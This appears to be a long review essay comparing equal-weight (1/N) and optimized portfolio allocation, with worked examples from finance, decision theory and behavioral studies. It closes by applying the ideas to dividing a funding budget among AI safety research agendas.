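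A monthly ratio of 0.8 is almost 3 a year, which is suspiciously high. The simulated analysts make independent mistakes, so combining 500 weak forecasts produces a very good one. Real analysts read the same news and often make the same mistakes. The portfolios would also be hard to hold in practice. In one version with 500 stocks, total long and short positions reached almost 17 times the investor's wealth. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent forecasts and no trading costs may favor optimization.

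Their more realistic test used real stocks from Europe, the United States and Asia excluding Japan, with roughly 1,500 to 3,000 stocks to choose from each month. They forecast returns from one variable at a time, such as dividend yield, recent price changes or return on equity, and fitted a single coefficient to all the stocks in a region. They deducted trading costs of half a percent and limited each position to what a $500 million fund could trade in a day. From 2000 to 2014, the correlation between forecasts and returns never exceeded 0.03, and it was negative in 5 of the 21 cases. The optimized portfolios nevertheless had monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.26 to 0.34 in Asia, compared with 0.09 for 1/N, and 0.22 to 0.36 in Europe, compared with 0.07. In the United States they ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, compared with 0.11, but most of the differences there were not significant.

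The forecasts probably don't explain why the optimized portfolios did better. The minimum-variance portfolio, which uses no forecasts, had a ratio of 0.27 in both Asia and Europe. In the United States its ratio was 0.31, higher than that of any of the seven forecasting models. In Asia, forecasts based on the ratio of book value to price had a correlation of −0.022 with actual outcomes, yet the portfolio that used them still had a ratio of 0.26. The results are good evidence that an optimizer can beat 1/N on a long list of stocks with fairly simple estimates of risk, but much weaker evidence that forecasting helps.

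Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Comment*, object that the theory assumes away most estimation error, including error in the covariances and in the model itself. In their simulations with 5 to 500 stocks and an IC of 0.1, 1/N still beat an optimizer that could sell short. They think the optimizer might need an IC of 0.3 or more to win, far above what forecasters usually achieve. They recommend their own optimizer instead.

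Allen and colleagues replied, by Collins's account, that they had not left these errors out and had used richer and more frequent data than most comparisons. Their simulations partly answer the charge about covariances. With 500 stocks, a manager who estimated the covariances had a Sharpe ratio of 0.82, and one who knew them had 0.86. But the manager estimated them with the same one-factor model that generated the returns, so there was no error from using the wrong model. The required skill could be 0.07 or 0.3 depending on such assumptions, and neither simulation can show which assumptions fit a real market.

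### Mixing equal and estimated weights

Tu and Zhou avoid choosing between the two approaches. They put a share δ of the portfolio into the estimated weights and the remaining 1 − δ into equal weights:

w = (1 − δ)w_ew + δŵ.

Here w_ew is the equal split and ŵ the estimated portfolio. Write π₁ for the squared distance between the equal split and the true optimum, with the distance measured in risk. This is the bias of 1/N, and more data will not reduce it. Write π₂ for the average squared distance between the estimated portfolio and the true optimum, which comes from noise and shrinks as data accumulate. If the estimated weights are right on average, the two kinds of error don't interact, and the expected loss of the mixture is

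(γ/2)[(1 − δ)²π₁ + δ²π₂].

The loss is smallest where moving a little more money from one portfolio to the other makes no difference, which happens when (1 − δ)π₁ = δπ₂. So the best share is

δ\* = π₁/(π₁ + π₂).

The investor should trust the estimates more when 1/N is far from the optimum and less when the estimates are noisy. With the best mix of the two portfolios, the loss is proportional to π₁π₂/(π₁ + π₂), which is smaller than the loss of either portfolio alone. If the two are equally bad, an even mix halves the loss, for the same reason that holding two unrelated stocks reduces risk.

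This formula also helps interpret the 3,000 months in the 2009 paper. When the investor knows the covariances and has scaled the equal split to the right total, π₁ is proportional to S\*² − S_ew² and π₂ to N/M. DeMiguel and colleagues looked for the length of history that makes these two quantities equal, and at that length the best mixture is half and half. An investor with less data can still use the estimates, but should give them a smaller share. In the paper's example with 25 assets and 120 months, that share is 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.208), or just under 4%, and the mixture removes only 4% of the loss from equal weighting. If the difference in squared Sharpe ratios were ten times as large, the share would be 28%.

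An investor has to estimate δ\*, but this is only one number, compared with hundreds of weights and covariances. Tu and Zhou tested how well the estimate works by simulating 25 assets whose returns depend on three factors, with small deviations that make 1/N clearly suboptimal. With 120 months of data, the best share for the plug-in rule was 15.74%, and the average estimate was 20.56%. With 6,000 months (500 years), the best share was 92.27%, which left nearly 8% in the equal split.

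For an investor with a risk aversion of 3, the certainty-equivalent return was 14.60% a year for the true optimum and 3.85% for 1/N. With 120 months of data, the plug-in rule gave −81.09% alone and 3.84% when mixed with 1/N, almost the same as 1/N alone. The Bayes-Stein rule gave −7.85% alone and 5.79% when mixed with 1/N, which was better than either rule alone. Mixing 1/N with Kan and Zhou's three-fund rule gave 5.09%.

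In a simpler market where 1/N was already close to the best portfolio (3.89% out of a possible 4.17%), all four of their mixtures did worse than 1/N at 120 months. There was almost nothing to gain, and the loss from error in estimating δ was larger than the possible gain.

Tu and Zhou also tried the mixtures on seven real datasets, most of them from the 2009 test. The results are certainty-equivalent returns in percent a year, using a 120-month window. The number of assets is in brackets.

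| | 1/N | Plug-in | Plug-in mixed with 1/N | Three-fund | Three-fund mixed with 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industries (11) | 3.66 | −38.18 | −1.39 | −3.59 | 3.02 |
| International (9) | 3.26 | −18.30 | −0.34 | −3.42 | 1.79 |
| Three broad portfolios (3) | 4.33 | 4.90 | 6.39 | 9.51 | 8.54 |
| Size and book value, one added (21) | 5.27 | −100.69 | 22.25 | 20.75 | 28.97 |
| Size and book value, four added (24) | 5.92 | −128.59 | 26.06 | 22.01 | 29.35 |
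| Size and book value, three added (28) | 5.51 | −194.33 | 14.62 | 9.15 | 19.36 |
| 49 industries, three added (52) | 5.14 | −1173.78 | −6.40 | −17.77 | 8.51 |

The three-fund mixture beat 1/N in five of the seven datasets, and in six when Tu and Zhou used 240 months of data. It beat the unmixed three-fund rule on every dataset except the three broad portfolios. On the 49 industries, the mixture did better than both of its components, 1/N at 5.14% and the three-fund rule at −17.77%.

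By far the largest gains come from three heavily overlapping datasets of stocks grouped by size and book value. The returns are also before trading costs, which would substantially reduce the 29% a year that one rule reaches by taking large long and short positions. On the plain industry and international data, 1/N still did better at 120 months.

### How many of the victories are real

Researchers who want to beat 1/N can try many rules on the same few datasets and publish the ones that work, which is called data snooping. If 20 rules are no better than 1/N and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test by luck. Data snooping can happen without anyone meaning to deceive, because each new author has read the earlier papers and knows what worked on these data.

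According to Collins, Hsu and colleagues (2018) conclude that nearly all the papers claiming that optimization beats equal weighting suffer from data snooping, and that most of the advantage disappears after correcting for it. Collins adds that "out of sample" in these studies means data the optimizer hasn't used, but the researchers had usually seen the results before they wrote about them. A test on future returns would be much more convincing.

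Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*, examined the choice of datasets by retesting thirteen rules whose inventors had reported that they beat 1/N. These included three of Tu and Zhou's mixtures and nine of Kirby and Ostdiek's timing rules. On a standard dataset of 25 US portfolios grouped by size and book value, nearly all of them beat 1/N again. The mixtures had certainty-equivalent returns of 24% to 28% a year, against 6.14% for 1/N.

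Li then drew 6,000 datasets at random from US stocks, each covering 20 years between 1926 and 2014. Half contained 10, 25 or 50 individual stocks, and the other half the same numbers of randomly formed portfolios. Most of the thirteen rules now did worse than 1/N on average, and none beat it significantly in more than about 10% of the datasets. With 10 stocks, the mixtures beat 1/N less than 30% of the time. The mildest form of volatility timing did best, with a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in 61% of those datasets but a higher certainty-equivalent return in only 48%.

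The 10% figure is weaker evidence against optimization than it seems, because each rule had only ten years of test data, and even a real advantage will rarely be statistically significant over such a period. The averages are more informative, and they favor 1/N over the mixtures. But randomly formed portfolios are very similar, so an equal split among them is close to the best anyone could do, whereas stocks grouped by size and book value have persistent differences that an optimizer can use. Li's results show that the published wins don't generalize to an arbitrary list of stocks, but they don't show that those wins were due to chance.

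A 2017 paper by Valeriy Zakamulin raises the same disagreement. It traced the success of optimizers to the unusually good performance of low-volatility stocks in the popular datasets. Collins isn't convinced that this is a flaw, since an optimizer that finds a real pattern is working as intended. He also points out that a simpler rule might exploit the same pattern without any optimization.

Li proposes choosing between 1/N and an optimizer depending on the assets. An investor loses more by splitting evenly when expected returns differ more and volatilities are smaller. Li estimated from past data when each rule would do better, switched accordingly, and reports that this beat both 1/N and each of the thirteen rules used alone. However, the 6,000 datasets all come from the same stock market history, and Li treats them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

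A test on new data is harder to game. When Gelmini and Uberti extended the 2009 test to 2023, they found 19 wins over 1/N on the Sharpe ratio that were significant at the 10% level, up from 5 in the original, and 12 on certainty-equivalent return, up from 2. Twelve rules and six datasets give 72 comparisons, so luck alone would produce about seven wins if every rule were exactly as good as 1/N. Nineteen is clearly more, though the datasets overlap, so wins come in clusters.

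The plug-in rule without short sales, one of the crudest, did surprisingly well in this update. It had a higher certainty-equivalent return than 1/N in five of the six datasets, and all five differences were significant at the 10% level. With 60 months of data, only two were.

Gelmini and Uberti also let the estimation window grow to include all past data. On the US industries, this raised the monthly Sharpe ratio of the unrestricted plug-in rule from 0.06 to 0.39, against 0.22 for 1/N. On the S&P sectors, where the history was much shorter, the ratio fell slightly and stayed below that of 1/N. They also tested a newer rule, equal risk contribution, which sets weights so that every asset adds the same amount of risk. Its Sharpe ratio was significantly higher than that of 1/N in three datasets, but the weights were so close to equal that the gains were mostly small.

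Combining minimum variance with 1/N worked well in two datasets, but the mixture had a Sharpe ratio of −0.33 on the size and book-value data with four portfolios added. This was because minimum variance had failed on that data and the mixture gave it too much weight.

Both sides can now accept that portfolios optimized using average returns from a short history, with short selling allowed, usually do worse than 1/N. The rules that beat 1/N with some regularity use inputs that are easier to estimate accurately, such as volatilities, a long-run premium for stocks over bonds, or one coefficient estimated from thousands of stocks. Mixing the equal split with an optimized portfolio is a serious rival to using either alone, because a mixture can use weaker information without relying on it completely. But it requires a reasonable estimate of how far the equal split is from the best one, and when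 that distance is small, even a slight error in the estimate makes 1/N the better choice.

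## Models in which equal weighting is the best choice

An equal split might be the best one, or close to it, for two different reasons. The options may be alike in the ways that matter, so that even an investor with perfect knowledge would split almost evenly. Or the investor may know too little to tell the options apart, and so splits evenly although someone better informed would not.

### Assets that add the same amount of risk

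Take an investor who only wants the lowest possible variance. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones, and they are equal exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call this the "Golden Criterion" and concede that the algebra is simple. The assets don't need to have the same volatility, as this example shows:

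| | A | B | C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The variances are on the diagonal. B is the most volatile asset, but it moves less closely with the others, which makes up for it. An asset's covariance with the equal portfolio is its row sum divided by three, so it is 2 for all three assets. Moving a little money from one to another therefore doesn't reduce the risk. The equal split has a variance of 2, while weighting each asset by the inverse of its variance gives 2.04.

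If B's variance rises from 5 to 8, the row sums become 6, 9 and 6, and the best weights are 33%, 22% and 44%. But the equal split is only about 2.5% more volatile than the best one, so departing this far from equal row sums adds little risk.

For an investor who wants the highest Sharpe ratio, expected returns matter too. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) shows that a portfolio has the highest Sharpe ratio if and only if each asset's expected excess return (its expected return above the risk-free rate) is proportional to its covariance with that portfolio. For 1/N, expected excess returns must therefore be proportional to the row sums of the covariance matrix. With row sums of 6, 9 and 6, B's expected excess return would have to be 1.5 times that of A or C.

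Real assets will practically never meet this condition exactly. Noguer i Alonso proves that, for small departures from it, the loss in squared Sharpe ratio grows with the square of the departure, and describes equal weighting as "Never optimal, rarely costly." "Rarely costly" is too favorable, because departures are sometimes large, as in Tu and Zhou's data on stocks grouped by size and book value.

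### One common factor

With many assets, 1/N can come close to the highest Sharpe ratio even when the row sums differ. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou assume that a single factor drives all returns:

Rᵢ = βᵢR_q + εᵢ.

Here Rᵢ is asset i's return above the risk-free rate, R_q is the return on the factor, βᵢ is the asset's exposure to the factor, and εᵢ is the asset's own random movement. An equal split earns the average β times R_q, plus the average of the εᵢ. If the εᵢ are uncorrelated and none has a variance above σ²_max, the variance of their average is at most σ²_max/N, which goes to zero as N grows. The portfolio therefore approaches a multiple of the factor, with the factor's Sharpe ratio. By assumption, no portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio than the factor, so 1/N approaches the optimum regardless of the length of the data history.

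Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification*, give a formula for how quickly this happens. If the average β is 1, the market's volatility is σ_m and each asset's own volatility is s, then 1/N achieves a share of the best Sharpe ratio equal to

1/√(1 + s²/(Nσ_m²)).

With a market volatility of 16% and an asset-specific volatility of 20%, the share is 87% with 5 assets, 97% with 25 and 99% with 100. If the asset-specific volatility is 75%, the share with 25 assets falls to 73%. DeMiguel and colleagues used these volatilities in their two simulated markets, so the formula explains most of why 1/N did well in one and much worse in the other.

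Yuan and Zhou ran simulations with parameters based on US stock portfolios, in which the highest possible annual Sharpe ratio was 0.5. The equal split had a ratio of 0.41 with 5 assets, 0.475 with 25 and 0.497 with 100. Yuan and Zhou describe the result for 5 assets as about 90% of the optimum, but it is 81% by their figures. Doubling the spread of the βs lowered the ratio for 50 assets only from 0.489 to 0.485.

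Real stocks don't fit the model so well. Yuan and Zhou built equally weighted portfolios of random S&P 500 stocks, using data from 1957 to 2021. Portfolios of 25 stocks had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.55 before trading costs, slightly above the index's 0.49. But when they sorted the index's stocks into ten groups by size, the best combination of the groups in hindsight had a ratio of 0.97. Errors in the estimated means inflate this figure, but correcting for the expected inflation lowers it only to about 0.89. Yuan and Zhou accept this as evidence of more than one factor, though they doubt that an investor could have found the better portfolio in advance.

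The model also rules out mispricing, meaning returns that the factor doesn't explain. Yan and Zhang note that if each asset i earns αᵢ more than its β justifies, the best squared Sharpe ratio equals the market's squared ratio plus the sum of (αᵢ/s)² over all assets. If the market's Sharpe ratio is 0.5 and there are 100 assets, each with an asset-specific volatility of 20% and mispriced by 1% a year in one direction or the other, the best possible ratio is about 0.71. The 1/N portfolio's ratio stays near 0.5 because the mispricings cancel out.

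Whether an investor can exploit this depends on how many years of data are available. Each asset adds (α/s)² to the gain from optimizing and, by the 2009 inequality, 1/T to the loss from estimation error, where T is the number of years. Optimizing therefore beats 1/N when T exceeds (s/α)², which is 400 years for a mispricing of 1% but only 25 years for one of 4%. Adding more assets of the same kind widens the gap between the two strategies but doesn't change which does better. This fits Yan and Zhang's finding that optimized portfolios can beat 1/N with many assets if the mispricing is large enough. In their simulations, 1/N also beat the minimum-variance portfolio, even when that portfolio was built from the true covariances, because minimum-variance weights ignore mispricing.

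### What the plug-in rule keeps

Yuan and Zhou also give a formula for the share of the true Sharpe ratio, SR, that the plug-in rule keeps when both the number of assets N and the number of months T are large:

√[(1 − η)/(1 + η/SR²)], with η = N/T.

The 1 − η term reflects errors in the estimated covariances, and the η/SR² term reflects errors in the estimated means. For a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.144 (0.5 a year), 25 assets and 120 months, η is 0.208 and η/SR² is 10, so the rule keeps √(0.792/11), or 27%, of the Sharpe ratio. With 250 assets and 1,200 months, it still keeps 27% at the same Sharpe ratio, because only the ratio of assets to months matters. More data therefore don't help if the number of assets grows at the same rate.

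They use this to check the figure of 3,000 months. If 1/N achieves a share δ of the true Sharpe ratio, it beats the plug-in rule when

η > (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²/SR²).

With δ = 85% and the same SR, the right side is 0.78%, so the plug-in rule needs more than 3,205 months with 25 assets and 6,410 with 50. Yuan and Zhou call this a theoretical confirmation, but they chose the 85%, and the required number of months depends heavily on it. With 25 assets, the rule would need about 430 months at 50% and more than 11,000 at 95%.

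If the minimum-variance portfolio would achieve a share ρ of the best Sharpe ratio with the true covariances, it achieves a share ρ√(1 − η) with estimated ones. With η = 0.2 and the same SR, it beats the plug-in rule when ρ is above 31%, which helps explain why ignoring the means worked in the 2009 test. With far more data (η = 0.01), the threshold rises to 82%.

To see when mixtures help, Yuan and Zhou divided US stocks into N groups by company size and estimated everything from the previous 360 months. These are the annual Sharpe ratios from 2003 to early 2022:

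| N | 1/N | Minimum variance | Minimum variance mixed with 1/N | Plug-in | Plug-in mixed with 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Both mixtures beat 1/N with up to 20 groups. With 50 groups, only the minimum-variance mixture did, and with 100 it tied, although the text says it lost. With 5 or 10 groups, mixing did not improve on the estimated portfolio alone, and it made the plug-in rule worse. The test covers one set of stocks over 19 years, so small differences mean little. The mixtures also did less well with a shorter estimation window.

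When there are more assets than months of data, the ordinary covariance estimate can't be inverted. Yuan and Zhou then add outside information by combining 1/N with portfolios based on known "anomalies", patterns in stock returns that standard theory doesn't explain. From 1983 to 2021, 1/N had a Sharpe ratio of 0.73, compared with 1.97 for the combination with the strongest 5% of 151 anomalies. An investor in 1983 would not have known about many of these patterns, and Yuan and Zhou warn that anomalies tend to weaken over time.

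### Guarding against the worst case

An investor may split evenly for lack of knowledge, even if the assets are very different. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, study an investor who has an estimated distribution of returns but doesn't trust it. This investor considers every distribution within a distance κ of the estimate and chooses the weights whose risk is lowest in the worst case. The distance, known as the Wasserstein or Kantorovich metric, measures how far outcomes have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For a broad class of risk measures,

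worst-case risk = estimated risk + Cκ‖w‖,

where C is a constant and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated the portfolio is. In the mean-variance version, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. With four assets it is 1 if everything is in one asset and 0.5 for an equal split, which is the lowest possible value. As κ grows, the second term outweighs the first and the best portfolio moves towards 1/N.

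A simple case shows how fast. Suppose someone cares only about the average return, can't sell short, and estimates 8% for one option and 4% for the other. The true averages may miss these estimates by any two errors whose squares add up to at most κ². The worst-case average return is then

8w₁ + 4w₂ − κ√(w₁² + w₂²).

At κ = 4 percentage points, the best choice is still to put everything into the first option. The best split is 65/35 at κ = 10, 57/43 at κ = 20, and 54/46 at κ = 40. The split is nearly equal only when the possible error is several times the estimated difference.

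Pflug and colleagues tried their method on seven indexes of stocks, bonds, property and gold, using 151 weeks of returns from 2007 to 2010. For an investor concerned with the average of the worst losses, the best portfolio was exactly 1/N once κ reached 0.026. That value corresponds to an average shift in weekly returns of 2.6 percentage points, summed over the seven indexes. In the mean-variance version, the weights came close to equal but never became exactly equal.

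But the equal shares depend on measuring errors in every option on the same scale. In the two-option example, the possible errors form a circle, so an error of five points is as plausible for one option as for the other. If errors in the first option can be three times as large, the circle becomes an ellipse and the penalty becomes κ√(9w₁² + w₂²). As κ grows, the best split now approaches 10/90, even though the investor is just as cautious and more uncertain than before. So the theorem shows that an investor who fears large errors should spread money around, but the equal shares come from assuming equal uncertainty about every option.

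Noguer i Alonso uses the same assumption, without considering worst cases, to show that 1/N is the best choice for an investor whose beliefs would stay the same if the assets swapped names. With two assets, if 60/40 were best for such an investor, 40/60 would be equally good, and anyone who dislikes risk would do at least as well with the average of the two, 50/50. An investor who knows the volatilities but has symmetrical beliefs about everything else should instead weight each asset by the inverse of its volatility.

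The worst-case approach does not favor spreading money under every kind of ambiguity. *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Hsieh and Gan, 2026) considers returns with known upper and lower limits, with no short sales. Once the ambiguity set includes every distribution within those limits, the worst case is that all assets hit their lower limits together, which diversification can't prevent. The best choice by this criterion is to put everything into the asset with the highest lower limit. If one asset can lose at most 20% and another at most 30%, the first gets the whole budget. If the lower limits are the same, every split is equally good. Pflug and colleagues don't limit how bad returns can be, so a concentrated portfolio is always exposed to a larger error. They also note that their proof doesn't cover ambiguity sets built with another common measure,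 the Kullback-Leibler distance.

Pflug and colleagues argue that when 1/N beats more sophisticated methods, this is a clear sign that the investor's model of returns isn't accurate enough, though they do not recommend 1/N in general. But 1/N also does well in a market with one common factor, even if the model is quite good, so its success may have another explanation. Investors may also know more than the theorem assumes. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, note that the distribution of a single asset's returns can often be estimated accurately, though as Merton showed, this is least true of the mean.

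A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, applies the theorem to charitable donations and correctly states that it requires ambiguity to be "similar and high for all options." The post treats doing nothing as one more option, which would get only 1/N of the budget, so the allocation also depends on which options the donor lists.

### Minimizing regret

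The economist Charles Manski also argues for dividing a budget when the best option is unknown, but his method doesn't generally lead to equal shares. He uses the minimax-regret rule, under which a planner chooses the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the best choice would have achieved and what the actual choice achieved. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) shows that a planner following this rule divides between options in a large class of problems. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) compares an existing policy with a new one and finds that the rule always divides people between them when it is unclear which is better, unless there are large fixed costs or ethical objections.

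Suppose an established program produces 5 units of benefit per million dollars, and a new one produces between 2 and 11. The new program could be better by up to 6 units or worse by up to 3. If the new program gets a share s of the budget, the planner's regret per million dollars is 6(1 − s) in the new program's best case and 3s in its worst case. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at s = 2/3. The largest possible regret is then 2, compared with 3 for an equal split or for putting everything into the new program, and 6 for putting everything into the established one.

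In general, if the new option could be better by U or worse by L, its share is U/(U + L), which is one half only when U and L are equal. A planner who looked only at the worst outcome would put everything into the old program, because its value of 5 is higher than the new program's worst case of 2. A planner who used the midpoint of the new program's range, 6.5, would put everything into the new program.

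With more than two options, the minimax-regret split may give some of them nothing. For example, if three options are each worth at least 0 per unit of budget and at most 10, 10 and 2, the minimax-regret split is 50/50/0, with a largest regret of 5. An equal three-way split has a largest regret of 6.7 because it spends a third of the budget on the option worth at most 2.

The planner needs believable bounds, though not probabilities. If enthusiasts persuade the planner that the new program could produce 20 units instead of 11, the program's share rises from 67% to 83%, even if that outcome is very unlikely. Once the planner has sample data, minimizing regret doesn't always lead to a split. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) notes that rules based on average regret may assign everyone to one treatment, even when the data leave the treatments' effects partly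 unknown.

Dividing people between treatments also means treating similar people differently, which some may consider unfair. Manski discusses this objection in a 2025 chapter, also called *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*. But dividing people also lets a planner compare the results and change the shares for the next group, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. This gives the planner a reason to try several options even when they know more about some than others, though the shares don't have to be equal.

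## Savers, firms and the question of what to count as one option

Markowitz also gave regret as his reason for dividing his retirement savings evenly. Collins quotes a story by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in which Markowitz expected to feel stupid if the stock market soared while he was out of it, or crashed while he was in it, so he went 50-50. Gigerenzer presents this as the 1/N rule applied to N funds, but Markowitz described only two options, being in the market or out of it. An equal split depends on what counts as one option, and the 1/N rule gives no way to decide that. Collins asks whether N is two or five for someone choosing among two bonds and three stocks. If it is two, stocks get 50% of the money, and if it is five, they get 60%. With two bonds and eight stocks, the answers would be 50% and 80%.

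### Savers and the funds on offer

Employees in American 401(k) plans divide their retirement contributions among funds that their employer has selected. *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2001) tested whether the funds on offer affect how people divide their savings. Participants divided savings between a stock fund and a bond fund, a stock fund and a balanced fund (half stocks, half bonds), or a bond fund and a balanced fund. An even split would put 50% into stocks with the first pair, 75% with the second and 25% with the third. The average allocations to stocks were 54%, 73% and 35%, so people who presumably had similar attitudes to risk ended up with very different portfolios. Savers in actual retirement plans also held more in stocks where stock funds made up more of the funds on offer.

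Their plan data were totals for whole plans. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006) used individual records of 572,157 participants in about 640 plans, which offered between 4 and 59 funds, and found a much weaker effect. When the share of stock funds on the menu rose by 10 percentage points, the typical saver's allocation to stocks rose by 1.8 points, compared with about 7.6 points for the average allocation in the two-fund experiment. Nearly all the participants had menus with between 50% and 80% stock funds. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range would add 5.4 points to a typical stock allocation of 80%.

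This modest effect came from plans with up to ten funds, where a 10-point change in the menu went with a 2.9-point change in the allocation. In plans with more than ten, Huberman and Jiang could not distinguish the effect from zero. They add that a short menu may lack a fund the saver wants, in which case following the menu isn't a mistake. But few real menus were as lopsided as those in the experiment, so we can't tell from the records what savers would do with one that was.

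The number of funds people use helps reconcile the two results. Someone offered two funds has little choice but to use both or put everything into one. The savers in the records were offered a median of 13 funds and typically used three or four, however many their plan offered. Fewer than 0.5% used every fund available, but many split their money evenly among the funds they had picked. Among people who joined their plan in 2001, 64% of those using two funds divided their money about equally, as did 37% of those using four, 27% of those using five and 53% of those using ten. With six or seven funds the figure was only about 1%, perhaps because 100 doesn't divide neatly by either number. Many of these savers therefore did apply a 1/N rule, but most of their decision was in choosing which funds, and how many, to apply it to.

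### Business units and probabilities

Firms seem to do something similar with investment money. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, used archival data to show that companies spread capital too evenly over their business units, so strong divisions subsidize weak ones. Economists had usually blamed this on conflicts of interest between headquarters and division managers. Bardolet and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which experienced managers divided capital within a hypothetical firm, where no such conflicts existed. The allocations still depended on how the firm was organized into divisions and subdivisions. The same product line could receive a different amount as its own division than as part of a larger one.

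Firms can also spread capital evenly on purpose. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed the chief financial officers of 115 diversified European firms in 2010. Many said that their firms divided capital more evenly than financial criteria would suggest, most importantly because of the message the allocation sends to people inside and outside the firm. Cutting off a division's money, for example, might convince its staff and customers that it has no future. In *Commentary on “The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms”*, a chief executive writes that half of finance officers admit to such "corporate socialism". Executives may not know all their reasons or be willing to give them, so the survey doesn't rule out the bias that Bardolet and colleagues found in their experiments. Those experiments can't show how much that bias contributes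 to even allocation in real firms.

Estimating each option's chances instead of splitting equally doesn't avoid the problem, because the list of options also affects the estimates. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies in which people assigned probabilities to a list of possible events. People tended to give every event a similar probability. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal probabilities, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then don't adjust them enough. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

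*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes this with a model that mixes a person's underlying belief with the equal starting point. In its simplest form, the stated probability is

λb + (1 − λ)/n,

where b is the underlying belief, n the number of events listed, and λ the weight on the belief. Suppose someone really thinks an event has a 10% chance and gives half the weight to each part. If the list has two entries, the event and "anything else", they will say 30%. If someone breaks "anything else" into four separate events, they will say 15%.

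This works like shrinkage, which may well improve a noisy guess. But here the estimates shrink towards 1/n, so whoever writes the list of options also sets that value.

The effect extends to giving money away. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that small changes in presentation led people to group the options differently, which changed how they divided money among beneficiaries. Again the effect was weaker for people with relevant experience or strong preferences. A specialist funder of AI safety should therefore be less susceptible than a newcomer, although the result for experts in decision analysis suggests that general training in the subject isn't enough.

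### Drawing up a list of AI safety agendas

An investor can at least start from a list of securities, which are separate legal objects, but research agendas have no such boundaries. *Methodology*, part of a 2025 review of technical AI safety research, describes an agenda as an abstraction covering many papers and organizations, and notes that one organization can belong to several. An agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators." Some agendas are very coherent, such as the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Others are huge and have no leader, such as "iterative alignment", the review's name for a broad body of work that few of its contributors would consider an agenda.

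The team started from the previous year's list and divided the work on about 70 agendas among themselves. As papers came in, they made many local changes, "esp. splitting up and merging agendas." They also replaced the main division of the field, between "control" and "understanding", with one between "black-box" and "white-box" methods (roughly, those that study a model from the outside and those that look inside it). They tried grouping the papers automatically with software, but the results weren't very good. They say the list is specific to this year and will need to change.

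A funder who divided a budget equally among the agendas on the review team's list would give all of iterative alignment 1.4%, the same share as a project with a handful of researchers. The team doesn't suggest funding agendas this way, and this unevenness isn't a fault in a review meant to help readers find their way around the field.

The way agendas are listed can greatly change an equal split. Suppose a funder divides $4 million equally among four agendas: interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations, methods for controlling untrusted models, and theoretical work on how agents form goals. Each gets $1 million, or 25%. Then someone points out that interpretability is really three agendas, one that reverse-engineers circuits, one that trains simple detectors on a model's internal states, and one that traces a model's behavior back to its training data. The list now has six entries,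 and each gets about $667,000. Interpretability as a whole gets $2 million, or 50%, and each of the other three agendas loses a third of its money, even though nobody has learned anything about which research is more likely to work.

Under equal weighting, splitting one of N agendas into k parts raises its combined share from 1/N to k/(N + k − 1). On a list of 70, splitting one agenda into three raises its share from 1.4% to 4.2%, so a longer list doesn't protect against the problem. A funder who publicly promised equal shares would also give researchers a reason to describe one agenda as several.

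The longer list is sometimes better. Suppose the benefit from each agenda grows with the square root of the money it receives, so that four times the money gives twice the benefit. If the three kinds of interpretability are really one agenda, the six-way split produces 3.4% less benefit than the best division. If they are separate, with their own people and problems to solve, the six-way split is best, and giving them a combined 25% of the budget produces 3.4% less benefit. These differences are small because the example assumes all the agendas are equally promising. If interpretability turned out to be worthless, the six-way split would have wasted half the budget instead of a quarter.

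### Grouping and screening

One remedy is to split the budget equally between groups and then equally within each group. Interpretability then keeps its 25% however many parts it has, and its three parts get 8.3% each. This works well against accidental or strategic splitting, as long as the new entries stay in the same group. But someone has to choose the groups, and a mistake at that level misallocates more money because each group's share is larger than a single agenda's was. If a funder divided the field into two groups, one with two agendas and the other with eight, each agenda in the smaller group would get 25% of the budget and each one in the larger group 6.25%. The 2025 team changed their top-level division within a year. They also gave evaluations a top-level section because there was so much work on them, which is a reasonable way to organize a document but a questionable reason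 to give a subject a full group's share of the money.

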